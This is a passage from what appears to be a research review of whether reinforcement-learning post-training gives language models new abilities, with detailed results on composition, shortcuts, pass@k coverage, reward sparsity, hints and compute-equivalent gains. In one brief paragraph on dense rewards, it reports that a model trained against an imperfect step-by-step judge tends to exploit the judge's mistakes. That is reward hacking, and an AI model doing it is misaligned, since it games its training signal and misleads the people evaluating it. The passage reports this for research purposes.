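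The result partly passes the coverage test too. On problems with one or two functions, the model from the first stage caught up with the RL model as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with five functions, the RL model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that many pass@k studies missed such gains because they used problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts.

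RL on string functions also improved the model's performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers are combined to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through RFT solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. This rose to 20 percent after RL on single string functions and 35 percent after RL that included nested ones, even though none of the RL involved Countdown. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

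A defender of the sharpening view can reply that Llama had already read an enormous amount of code with nested function calls. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make this criticism in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, arguing that it is hard to tell whether a large pretrained model has learned to compose or is amplifying a pattern it already had. The first stage may even have caused the weakness that RL repaired, because every fine-tuning example involved a single function, which could have taught the model to stop after one. RL would then have restored a suppressed habit, which could also explain the growing lead on five-function problems. Testing the original Llama on nested problems, with the definitions in the prompt, would help to settle this. The experiment is good evidence that RL can get a general model to combine skills it wasn't combining on a toy task,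 but it doesn't show that the model had never been able to combine them.

### When RL fails to teach composition

Several other experiments found little or no composition from RL. In *OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark of mathematical generalisation, models that had mastered two skills separately through RL almost always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues argue that this happens because RL on separate skills never rewards combining them. Their single-function control supports this explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also supports it, having found that training on combined tasks helps with the individual skills more reliably than training on individual skills helps with combined tasks.

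In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers, and then ran RL on chains of three to five subproblems. RL improved accuracy substantially if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains. Without those chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the subproblems individually. Lack of incentive can't explain this failure, because the RL rewarded the model for combining subproblems.

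Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, got a similar result with programs that transform coloured grids. A model fine-tuned only on one-step programs still solved 0 percent of two-step problems after GRPO. Fine-tuning on two-step examples did teach composition, but only if the examples needed two steps. (Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally doesn't, because a single rotation has the same effect.) After training on examples with no such shortcut, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3 percent of two-step problems within 64 attempts, compared with 0.6 percent after training on examples with one. RL then added about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it didn't enable the model to write longer programs.

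The different outcomes may depend on whether the model ever succeeded during RL, since GRPO needs at least one success to learn from. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, which their model already solved some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL on chains of at least three parts, and Ma and Anand's model began with a success rate of zero. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3 percent with direct RL. A warm-up on worked examples of composition brought accuracy to 40 percent with the full set of functions, and RL then raised it to about 50 percent, using half the token budget of the failed runs.

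Someone who holds the sharpening view could therefore reasonably argue that a model must occasionally combine two skills by accident before RL can teach it to do so regularly. But Yuan and colleagues trained their model only on nesting two functions, and it then nested four and five. The simplest form of sharpening, which makes existing answers more likely, doesn't predict that.

### Shortcuts that the training data never contained

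Nobody outside Meta can check all of Llama's pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all of their model's pretraining data from a small grammar. The grammar has 20 letters, each with one or more possible expansions into strings of two to six letters. No two expansions are the same, so each can be undone in only one way. For example, if b expands to dff, then dff contracts only to b. The team pretrained a small transformer on random chains of these steps, each of which applies one rule.

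The RL task was to contract a long word into a single target letter within 256 tokens. In the easiest group of problems, the model had room to write out every contraction. Problems in the harder groups needed at least one more contraction than would fit, so the model had to find a shorter route. RL training included problems up to two contractions over the limit, and the tests included problems that exceeded it by more.

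The team tested the pretrained model on 80 problems, divided by difficulty into five groups of 16, and gave it 1,024 attempts at each problem. It solved 10 problems in the easiest group, then 3, 1, 0 and 0 in the successively harder groups. After RL, the model solved some problems in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts.

Because the grammar is known, the team could check every step the model wrote. Some steps were valid shortcuts. If ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, the model might rewrite bae directly as a, which is called a macro. It also learned to carry out two independent contractions at once. Neither kind of shortcut appeared in the pretraining data, which contained only single-rule steps. Macros started to become common around iteration 5,000 of RL and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about iteration 12,500. Iteration counts for such a small model don't translate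 directly to larger ones, but the delay is a reason not to rely too much on RL runs of a few hundred steps.

RFT on the same problems improved faster at first, then levelled off. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an attempt could contain an invalid rewrite and still earn it. RFT imitates everything in a successful attempt, including the invalid steps. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, GRPO changes the likelihood of that step in proportion to

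√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the second factor is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. GRPO therefore makes the rewrite less likely, while RFT would train the model to copy it from the successful attempt. In the experiment, RFT produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The shortcuts also depended on the order of steps in pretraining. When contractions in the pretraining data rarely followed one another, RL never reliably discovered macros. Adding more contractions without placing them one after another made little difference. RL seems to have compressed sequences that the model had seen in full. It therefore barely passes the strategy test, because a macro is two familiar steps with the line between them left out.

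Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. They disguised the logic gates as unfamiliar symbols and used SFT to teach the model to eliminate one gate at a time. Within a limit of 128 tokens, this model solved 39 of 40 circuits that didn't require a shortcut, but it rarely solved the others even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved this many with 16 attempts each:

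| Lines the model had to save | Circuits solved after RL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 of 40 |
| 2 | 20 of 40 |
| 3 | 6 of 40 |
| 4 | 4 of 40 |

Every step in these solutions was valid. The model correctly used one shortcut, simplifying X OR (Y XOR Y) to X, in 7 of the 9 test circuits where it applied. Neither the SFT examples nor the RL problems had required this shortcut. The model did not use a different kind of simplification, from (X AND Y) OR X to X, in any of the 11 circuits where that would have worked.

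The sharpening view's best reply is that the starting models may have known how to solve the harder problems but run out of tokens, in which case a longer limit would have closed much of the gap. The coverage result therefore depends on the token limit as well as the number of attempts. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data also probably included Boolean algebra, and the model may have recognised it behind the disguise, although its failure to use the second simplification, a textbook rule, is some evidence against this. Learning to skip steps is still useful to a model with a limited context, especially on a long project, but it is different from learning to solve problems that the model couldn't have solved at any length.

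### RL before supervised fine-tuning

RL usually comes after SFT in post-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order causes the narrowing that Yue and colleagues and others attribute to RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they tried RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, all on the same questions. By default, SFT used one worked solution per question, and RL used only the final answers.

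On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, RL raised pass@1 from about 2 percent to about 18 percent after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched the accuracy of SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions.

The order of training also affected coverage. RL applied directly to a checkpoint, without SFT, increased both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL only refines them, whereas without SFT the model has to explore.

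This supports the claim that RL can add coverage, but only up to 32 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models often needed more attempts than that to overtake the RL models. Most of those RL models were trained directly from a base model, so SFT can't fully explain the crossover, unless the Qwen base models' pretraining data already included many worked solutions. Some of the gain in the new experiment may come from learning the expected answer format, which the reward encouraged. The untrained checkpoints had eight examples in the prompt to help with the format, but the earliest ones may still have had trouble following it.

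The headline figures make the results look more consistent than they were. Some RL runs from checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed to improve, and the main results leave them out. On MATH, a harder benchmark, direct RL did worse than SFT until the team added more mathematics to pretraining. When SFT used about 23 varied worked solutions per question instead of one, it broadened what the model could solve more than RL's exploration did, beating RL on GSM8K at both 8 and 32 attempts.

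Bansal and colleagues used an ordinary language model and real mathematics, so their evidence is less artificial than that from the string and grammar experiments. But the model was very small and had about 1/300 as much pretraining data as the largest K2 model. They didn't look for methods absent from the pretraining data, which would have been hard to find because the data contained so much mathematics.

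The most useful result for a self-improvement loop may be that the training recipe affects how much RL narrows a model. When the team computed an SFT update and an RL update from the same starting point and averaged them, the model achieved the highest pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per question, though its pass@1 was lower than with SFT or RL alone. It also kept its general abilities, whereas SFT lowered scores on benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points. An agent searching for better recipes could find such improvements without changing pretraining.

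### Longer training and outside help

If new skills take thousands of steps to emerge, longer runs should reveal more of them. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a general 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 RL steps, and reported that it solved some problems that its starting model failed under extensive sampling. This is direct evidence of new coverage on ordinary reasoning tasks. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so some of the reasoning may have come from R1. The ProRL model was also one of the two small RL models that later did poorly on *MATH-Beyond*, so whatever coverage it gained didn't extend far into harder mathematics.

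*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changed which problems the model trains on. The method gives the model 256 attempts at each training problem, then selects ten problems that it barely solves and ten that it just fails. A teacher writes structured solutions to these twenty problems. The method trains the model on the solutions with SFT, then uses RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The team ran three rounds of this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

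Across two years of AIME problems and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed 538 problems within 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but total failures fell only to 350, so they also failed about 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The exact counts are a little uncertain because, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported percentages imply 53 initial failures but the reported count is 86.

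A bigger concern is that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0 percent on its first attempts at AIME 2024 here, while DeepSeek had reported 86 percent. Something in the test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, must have held it back, and training may have taught some of the models to cope with that. The teacher's worked solutions are another complication. There were only sixty over three rounds, but the main comparison with ordinary RL doesn't separate their effect from that of the curriculum. The study shows that post-training as a whole can extend a general model's measured coverage, but it provides much less evidence about what RL could do without a teacher.

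### Rare moves in chess

A correct solution may be rare because the model seldom produces one crucial step. This is easy to observe in chess, where a model assigns a probability to every legal move and researchers know which move is right. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and ran RL on chess puzzles.

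They first tested a precise version of the sharpening hypothesis, in which RL raises every move's probability to the same power α, greater than 1, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If α = 2, two moves with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent would go to about 69 and 31 percent. This rule never changes the order of the moves, so a move ranked tenth stays tenth. The rule fitted the data only moderately well, and the best value of α varied a lot from position to position.

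On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These effects partly cancelled out. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

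Making rare moves more likely could add coverage, because three moves in a row that each have a 4 percent chance would come up only about once in 16,000 tries. The gain would come only from combining moves the model already considered, and a defender of sharpening would point out that these moves aren't new, since each should turn up within a few dozen tries. Shen and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics but didn't repeat this step-by-step analysis there, so the finding about rare moves so far applies only to chess.

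### Methods the model can't build from old parts

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment shows more clearly what RL may fail to discover. In some of their problems, the model must apply a list of operations to a starting number, while in others it is given the operations and the result and must find the starting number. It can solve the second kind by working backwards, undoing each operation in turn. It can also work forwards with an unknown x and solve an equation at the end, but this was much harder for the model.

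They fine-tuned one group of models on forward solutions only and another on a mixture of forward and backward solutions, then trained both with RL on longer problems. On problems that asked for the starting number, RL raised the forward-only models' scores from 10.7 to 11.0 percent and the mixed models' scores from 27.1 to 94.1 percent. The mixed models learned which method suited each problem and got better at carrying it out. The forward-only models never started working backwards in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps. Qwen's pretraining data probably included examples of people undoing arithmetic operations, so the narrow fine-tuning may have suppressed a method the model once had. If so, RL didn't restore it.

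*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in a more open-ended task, writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. After RL, Qwen3-4B-Instruct could combine skills it had learned separately, which it could hardly do before. But it still scored near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths, that called for a different approach. These failures don't prove that RL can never find such methods, because the models were small, the runs were fairly short, and the macros in the grammar experiment took thousands of iterations to appear.

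A loop could still make a lot of progress by combining what its model already knows. With only 25 string functions, there are nearly ten million ordered sequences of five. Much post-training research also combines known techniques, as Bansal and colleagues did when they averaged SFT and RL updates. The loop would be more likely to get stuck on a problem that needs a method its model never tries. Krishnamurthy and colleagues removed that obstacle by including backward solutions in a fine-tuning set of only 2,048 examples. An agent with access to public data could do the same if someone had published suitable examples and the agent recognised that the model needed them.

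## What in the base model decides how far post-training can go?

RL strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally, so the most important property of a base model is how often it produces a complete, correct solution to the problems it will train on. The reliability of its component skills also matters, because improving them can make the model able to complete a long solution. But if a model has all the component skills and never combines them, a right-or-wrong reward usually provides no signal for RL to learn from.

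### Why RL stalls on problems the model never solves

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every rollout in the group fails. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.001 and G = 16, this is about 1.6 percent, so about 98 percent of groups provide no signal for that problem.

A group in which every rollout succeeds is as useless as one in which every rollout fails. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G rollouts, each with success probability p, is mixed as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. This chance peaks at p = 0.5. When p is small, it is close to Gp, so a problem that the model solves a tenth as often yields about a tenth as many useful groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL post-training, adds that the range of useful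 problems shrinks as the model improves, because the model starts to solve the easier ones every time.

The share of unsolved problems can be large. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a popular training set, within 32 attempts. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, before RL, failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, it still failed to solve more than three-quarters of the 147 in eight further attempts, and progress on them had stopped by about step 400.

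A model that solves a problem only a few percent of the time will often fail all eight attempts, so the true share of unsolved problems was probably lower than measured. The same run also raised average accuracy from 0.6 to 23.9 percent on 22 held-out problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. Practice on other problems can therefore make a problem solvable by improving the skills it needs, even when that problem gives no training signal of its own.

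Changing the RL algorithm has been less successful. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found it. Ordinary RL failed, as expected, and so did three methods meant to help when rewards are rare. Two of them score each step by completing the solution several times from before and after it and comparing the success rates, so the score is zero when every completion fails. The third encourages varied answers and made training unstable.

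Qu, Setlur and colleagues got similar results on competition problems that their model had failed 128 times. Rewarding the model for choosing tokens more randomly made its output increasingly chaotic and hardly increased the number of problems it solved. Training directly for pass@k did no better, because it also requires the model to succeed occasionally.

Adding easier problems to the training set helped with the graph task. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the large graphs as well with ordinary RL. A model trained only on these smaller graphs solved about 65 percent of the large ones. Two other kinds of easier graph didn't help with the large ones. Graphs with only two branches taught the model to check two branches and stop, and graphs with very short branches taught it to look up the answer without searching.

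On competition mathematics, Qu, Setlur and colleagues found that training a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones left it solving fewer of the hard problems than training on the hard ones alone. They attribute this to interference, in which RL keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the rest. The results probably differ from those on graphs because every graph needs the same search procedure, while two competition problems may have little in common. Easier problems seem to help if they exercise the method that the hard problem needs.

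### How better parts can produce a new whole

In the earlier example, a model completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 tries because it gets each step right only half the time. Only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, the model completes the task about 35 percent of the time. Nearly every group then contains a success, so RL can train on the whole task directly.

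Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, model the chance of solving a problem as the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that is right 30 percent of the time on each of five steps solves the problem 0.24 percent of the time and would usually fail 128 attempts in a row. If RL raises its accuracy to 70 percent per step, it solves the problem 17 percent of the time. They argue that RL has then created a new ability, even though it only sharpened old ones.

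To test this, they invented four symbolic systems with unfamiliar rules. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The others involved encrypted directions, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps of GRPO on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

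Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, 22.6 percent rose to a success rate of at least 12.5 percent, averaging about 60 percent. Across problems, the product of the accuracies on the individual steps correlated with accuracy on the whole problem at between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

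The correlations support the idea that better steps make longer solutions possible, but they don't show that the product gives the right success rate. If every model completed chains half as often as the product implies, the correlation would be just as high. A more general formula would be

P(whole) = c × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M,

where c is the chance that the model chooses the right steps and connects them properly. In Yuan and colleagues' string experiment, where the model trained only on single functions mostly failed to nest them, c was at most about 0.3. Wang and colleagues' problems repeated the same kind of operation, which probably made the steps easier to connect. When c is close to zero, improving the steps won't help.

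### When a model has the skills but not the solution

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* separates these two requirements and proposes measuring both before RL. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to take and given the previous result. Primitive coverage is scored by the weakest step, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

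If both measures are high, RL should mainly make good solutions more common. If the model has the steps but almost never produces a full solution, it needs help combining them. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs new training data first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end (12345 becomes 23451), and G adds three to the first digit (23451 becomes 53451). Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, ran the same 150 updates of GRPO on each, and tested them on 150 new problems. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL, in percent.

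| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, plus 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed sequences | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

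A checkpoint's ability to produce full solutions before RL was a good predictor of whether RL would help at all. RL improved all nine checkpoints that had already solved at least one test problem. Of the nine that had solved none in 64 attempts per problem, eight stayed at zero after RL. The table omits three of these nine, which were trained on F and 100 mixed sequences.

The exception was the Gemma model trained on F and G separately. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. These rare successes were apparently enough for RL to start from, so a test on a few hundred other problems can miss an ability that RL can build on.

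Primitive coverage predicted much less. Models that performed F and G almost perfectly still failed to improve in two cases out of three. Models trained on F and 300 mixed sequences scored near zero on G alone, yet RL improved them because they could use G inside a sequence. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage adds any predictive power. The results do show that RL can start working after training on few complete sequences, since a hundred examples were enough for all three models that could already perform both operations.

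### Changing the starting probability directly

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied how likely models were to produce the right answer before RL began. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make that answer more likely and another to suppress it almost completely. They then compared a right-or-wrong reward with a dense one, which gives partial credit.

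One task was to produce an exact film quotation, with partial credit for similar text. The other was a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and x = y = 0 is in both sets, so the answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter model judged which of five such milestones each attempt had reached and gave more credit for the later ones. The answer 118, which counts x = y = 0 twice, earned 0.6.

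| Task and model | Before RL | After right-or-wrong reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Same model, answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Clay and colleagues' experiments, dense rewards greatly improved learning from low starting probabilities but failed in every case where the model had never produced the target before RL. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with vanishingly small probability in the base model. The base model had also already solved the AIME problem in five of 128 attempts (3.9 percent), so a pass@k test would count it as solvable. On the quotation task, Qwen2-7B rose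 from a similar starting rate of 3.5 percent to 99.9 percent with the right-or-wrong reward, so there is no single threshold below which such rewards stop working.

One result suggests that dense rewards can do more. The model with the suppressed AIME answer never gave 117, but its average reward climbed to about 0.6. It had apparently relearned most of the derivation but not the final answer.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why partial credit could matter so much. It studies a simplified language model whose answers have N tokens. If the base model assigns the correct answer a reasonable probability α, the number of attempts that RL needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with N. A reward that checks every token avoids this.

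A ten-digit combination lock shows the difference between feedback on each step and feedback only on the final answer. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, you need at most 100 guesses, but if it opens only for the complete code, you may need ten billion. Real problems are easier than this worst case because they usually have many correct solutions and the base model does far better than random guessing. But starting with good coverage doesn't guarantee fast learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the model loses its good coverage during RL while its average reward is still rising, which makes the last improvements extremely slow.

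### How well can anyone predict the gains?

If the base model determines what RL can fix, separate RL runs from the same base model should improve performance on the same problems. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested this with 18 post-training runs, eight from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most were public checkpoints that different groups had trained with different data and algorithms. For each base model, Duan took competition problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than about 10 percent of attempts, and measured how much each run raised the success rate.

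Duan estimated from the agreement between halves of the set of runs that a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.9 with the average gain on each problem. A single run's gains were much less predictable, since only about a third of their variation was shared across runs. The average gains correlated at just 0.25 between the two base models. Labels for topic, number of steps and need for a key insight explained only about 2 percent of the predictable variation.

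Measurements made before training explained only part of what the runs shared. Duan tried the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to correct solutions, and a larger model's success rate, alone and in combination. The best of these explained 30 percent of the predictable variation for one base model and 24 percent for the other. Knowing which problems another group's checkpoint had improved on was more predictive. Its correlation was 0.52 on the first base model, compared with 0.33 for the combined measurements, and 0.34 compared with 0.17 on the second. This advantage was smaller but remained when Duan used separate samples to estimate the starting success rates.

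Duan concludes that the base model determines which problems post-training fixes. But DeepSeek made the first of these "base models" by fine-tuning the second on R1's solutions, so both have the same pretraining. Their low agreement suggests that earlier post-training can change which problems later RL will fix, although the first model was also allowed about ten times as many tokens per answer. This is encouraging for a loop that keeps its pretrained model fixed, because a different first stage may let RL fix different problems. The loop can also learn from its own earlier runs, which seem more informative than anything it could measure beforehand. Duan left out problems that the base model never solved, so the study doesn't show which of those post-training would fix.

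The same poor training can help one model and damage another, depending on the starting model. When Clay and colleagues gave random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, a Qwen mathematics model improved, while an OLMo 3 model fell from 86 to about 32 percent on grade-school word problems. They attribute this to random rewards reinforcing whatever a model already tends to answer, which helps only if those answers are mostly right.

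### Ways past the stall with a fixed base model

Most remedies for the stall bring in information from outside the model, so the remedies available to a self-improvement loop depend on which of the three rules it follows.

| Remedy | Checker only | Public data | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Yes, at a cost of about 1/p per success | Yes | Yes |
| Easier problems | If the model or a program can write them | Published problems | Problems written for the student |
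| Denser rewards | Only from the model's own judgement | Milestones from published solutions | The teacher's judgement of each step |
| Hints | From the model's own work | Parts of published solutions | Parts of the teacher's solutions |
| Worked examples | The model's own successes | Published solutions | Distillation on any problem the teacher solves |

Some of the best evidence is for training with hints. Zhu and Han had DeepSeek-V3.2 write solutions to the 147 problems that their small model had failed 64 times. Without hints, the small model solved 2.2 percent of them within eight attempts. This rose to 34 percent when it saw the first quarter of a solution and 85 percent when it saw the whole solution. They then trained the small model on 128 of the problems, gradually withdrawing the hints. Its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 36.8 to 47.3, compared with 44.3 for ordinary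 GRPO on all 2,000 problems, and its pass@k on AIME improved at every k up to 256. This result falls under the teacher rule because DeepSeek-V3.2 is a far stronger model.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues did something similar with solutions written by people, which the public-data rule allows. As a hint, they gave the model just enough of a solution for it to succeed at least once, and they trained it on the same problems with and without the hint. The model learned to solve problems that ordinary RL had left unsolved, even without hints. Fine-tuning on the human solutions worked less well, because the model either memorised them or developed an unreliable mixture of styles. The hints helped partly because the model went back over them in its own reasoning. When instructed not to repeat any of the hint, it did better with hints but worse without them.

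Dense rewards are harder to supply than Clay and colleagues' success might suggest. They wrote the milestones for one problem whose solution they knew, and they used a judge more than four times the size of the model being trained. Under the checker-only rule, a model could judge its own steps, but a model trained against an imperfect judge tends to exploit the judge's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of this problem with learned step-by-step rewards.

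That leaves easier problems as the most promising remedy under the checker-only rule. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), a model writes simpler versions of a hard problem and keeps those it answers consistently. One copy of the model then attempts the hard problem without seeing the worked solutions to the simpler versions. Another copy, which does see them, scores each token of the attempt, and the first copy learns to match those scores. The method needs no answer key, but a model can be consistently wrong. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested the order of training on logic puzzles, also without using correct answers. Accuracy rose from 31.0 to 44.8 percent when the model started with puzzles about two or three people before moving to four or five, compared with 41.2 percent when it saw them all together.

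The easier problems also have to help the model learn the harder ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that a model learned more about medium and hard programming problems from chains of easy, medium and hard versions of the same task than from unrelated problems of equal difficulty. A teacher model wrote those chains, but a frontier model would have to write its own, and for a problem that nobody has solved, there would be no way to tell in advance which simpler versions need the same method. Picking out the right versions wasn't necessary on the graph problems, at least. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed every size they had, including the two that had been useless on their own, and ordinary RL still learned to solve the largest.

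## How much has post-training gained from a single base model?

Developers' own releases are better evidence of how far post-training can take a base model in practice than RL runs of 200 steps on invented string functions, which can show what post-training is able to teach. Post-training has raised one small base model from about 16 to 80 points out of 100 on a mixed set of tasks, and a few developers have released successive models built on the same base. Human researchers produced most of these gains, often with help from stronger models, so the gains show how much room for improvement the base models had, but not how much of that improvement a model could have achieved unaided.

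### Converting gains into pretraining compute

A five-point gain on a mathematics benchmark isn't the same amount of progress as a five-point gain on a knowledge quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to match it, the CEG is C′/C.

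The survey used published results, not new experiments. It looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those benchmarks is above 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20.

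| Technique | CEG | Fine-tuning cost, share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (human examples and preferences) | over 3,900 in following instructions, over 130 on some other benchmarks, none on many | 0.31% | unchanged |
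| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| A trained verifier picks from 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

The last two rows don't change the model that writes the answers, so much of the survey is about prompts and harnesses, not post-training as defined here. The InstructGPT row shows how much the CEG depends on the benchmark. Extra pretraining does little to make a model follow instructions, so a technique that teaches this with little compute looks equivalent to an enormous amount of pretraining, even though it brings no gain on many other benchmarks. The individual figures can't just be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much the techniques gain when combined, or how the gains change as models get larger.

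The biggest change since 2023 is in how much compute post-training uses. In 2023, fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the RL run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute, and the growth in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold. Some later models have used more compute after pretraining than during it. If post-training uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a CEG of 10 means the developer needs almost ten times less total compute to reach the same performance. If it uses as much as pretraining, the reduction is only fivefold.

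The CEG has also become harder to calculate, because it compares a post-trained model with a base model that reaches the same score through more pretraining. Many base models score zero on tasks that require acting over many steps, and nobody knows how much more pretraining they would need to match a trained agent.

### Where an RL run levels off

A compute-equivalent gain describes one finished improvement. To estimate how much further training could go, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the progress of RL runs:

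R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

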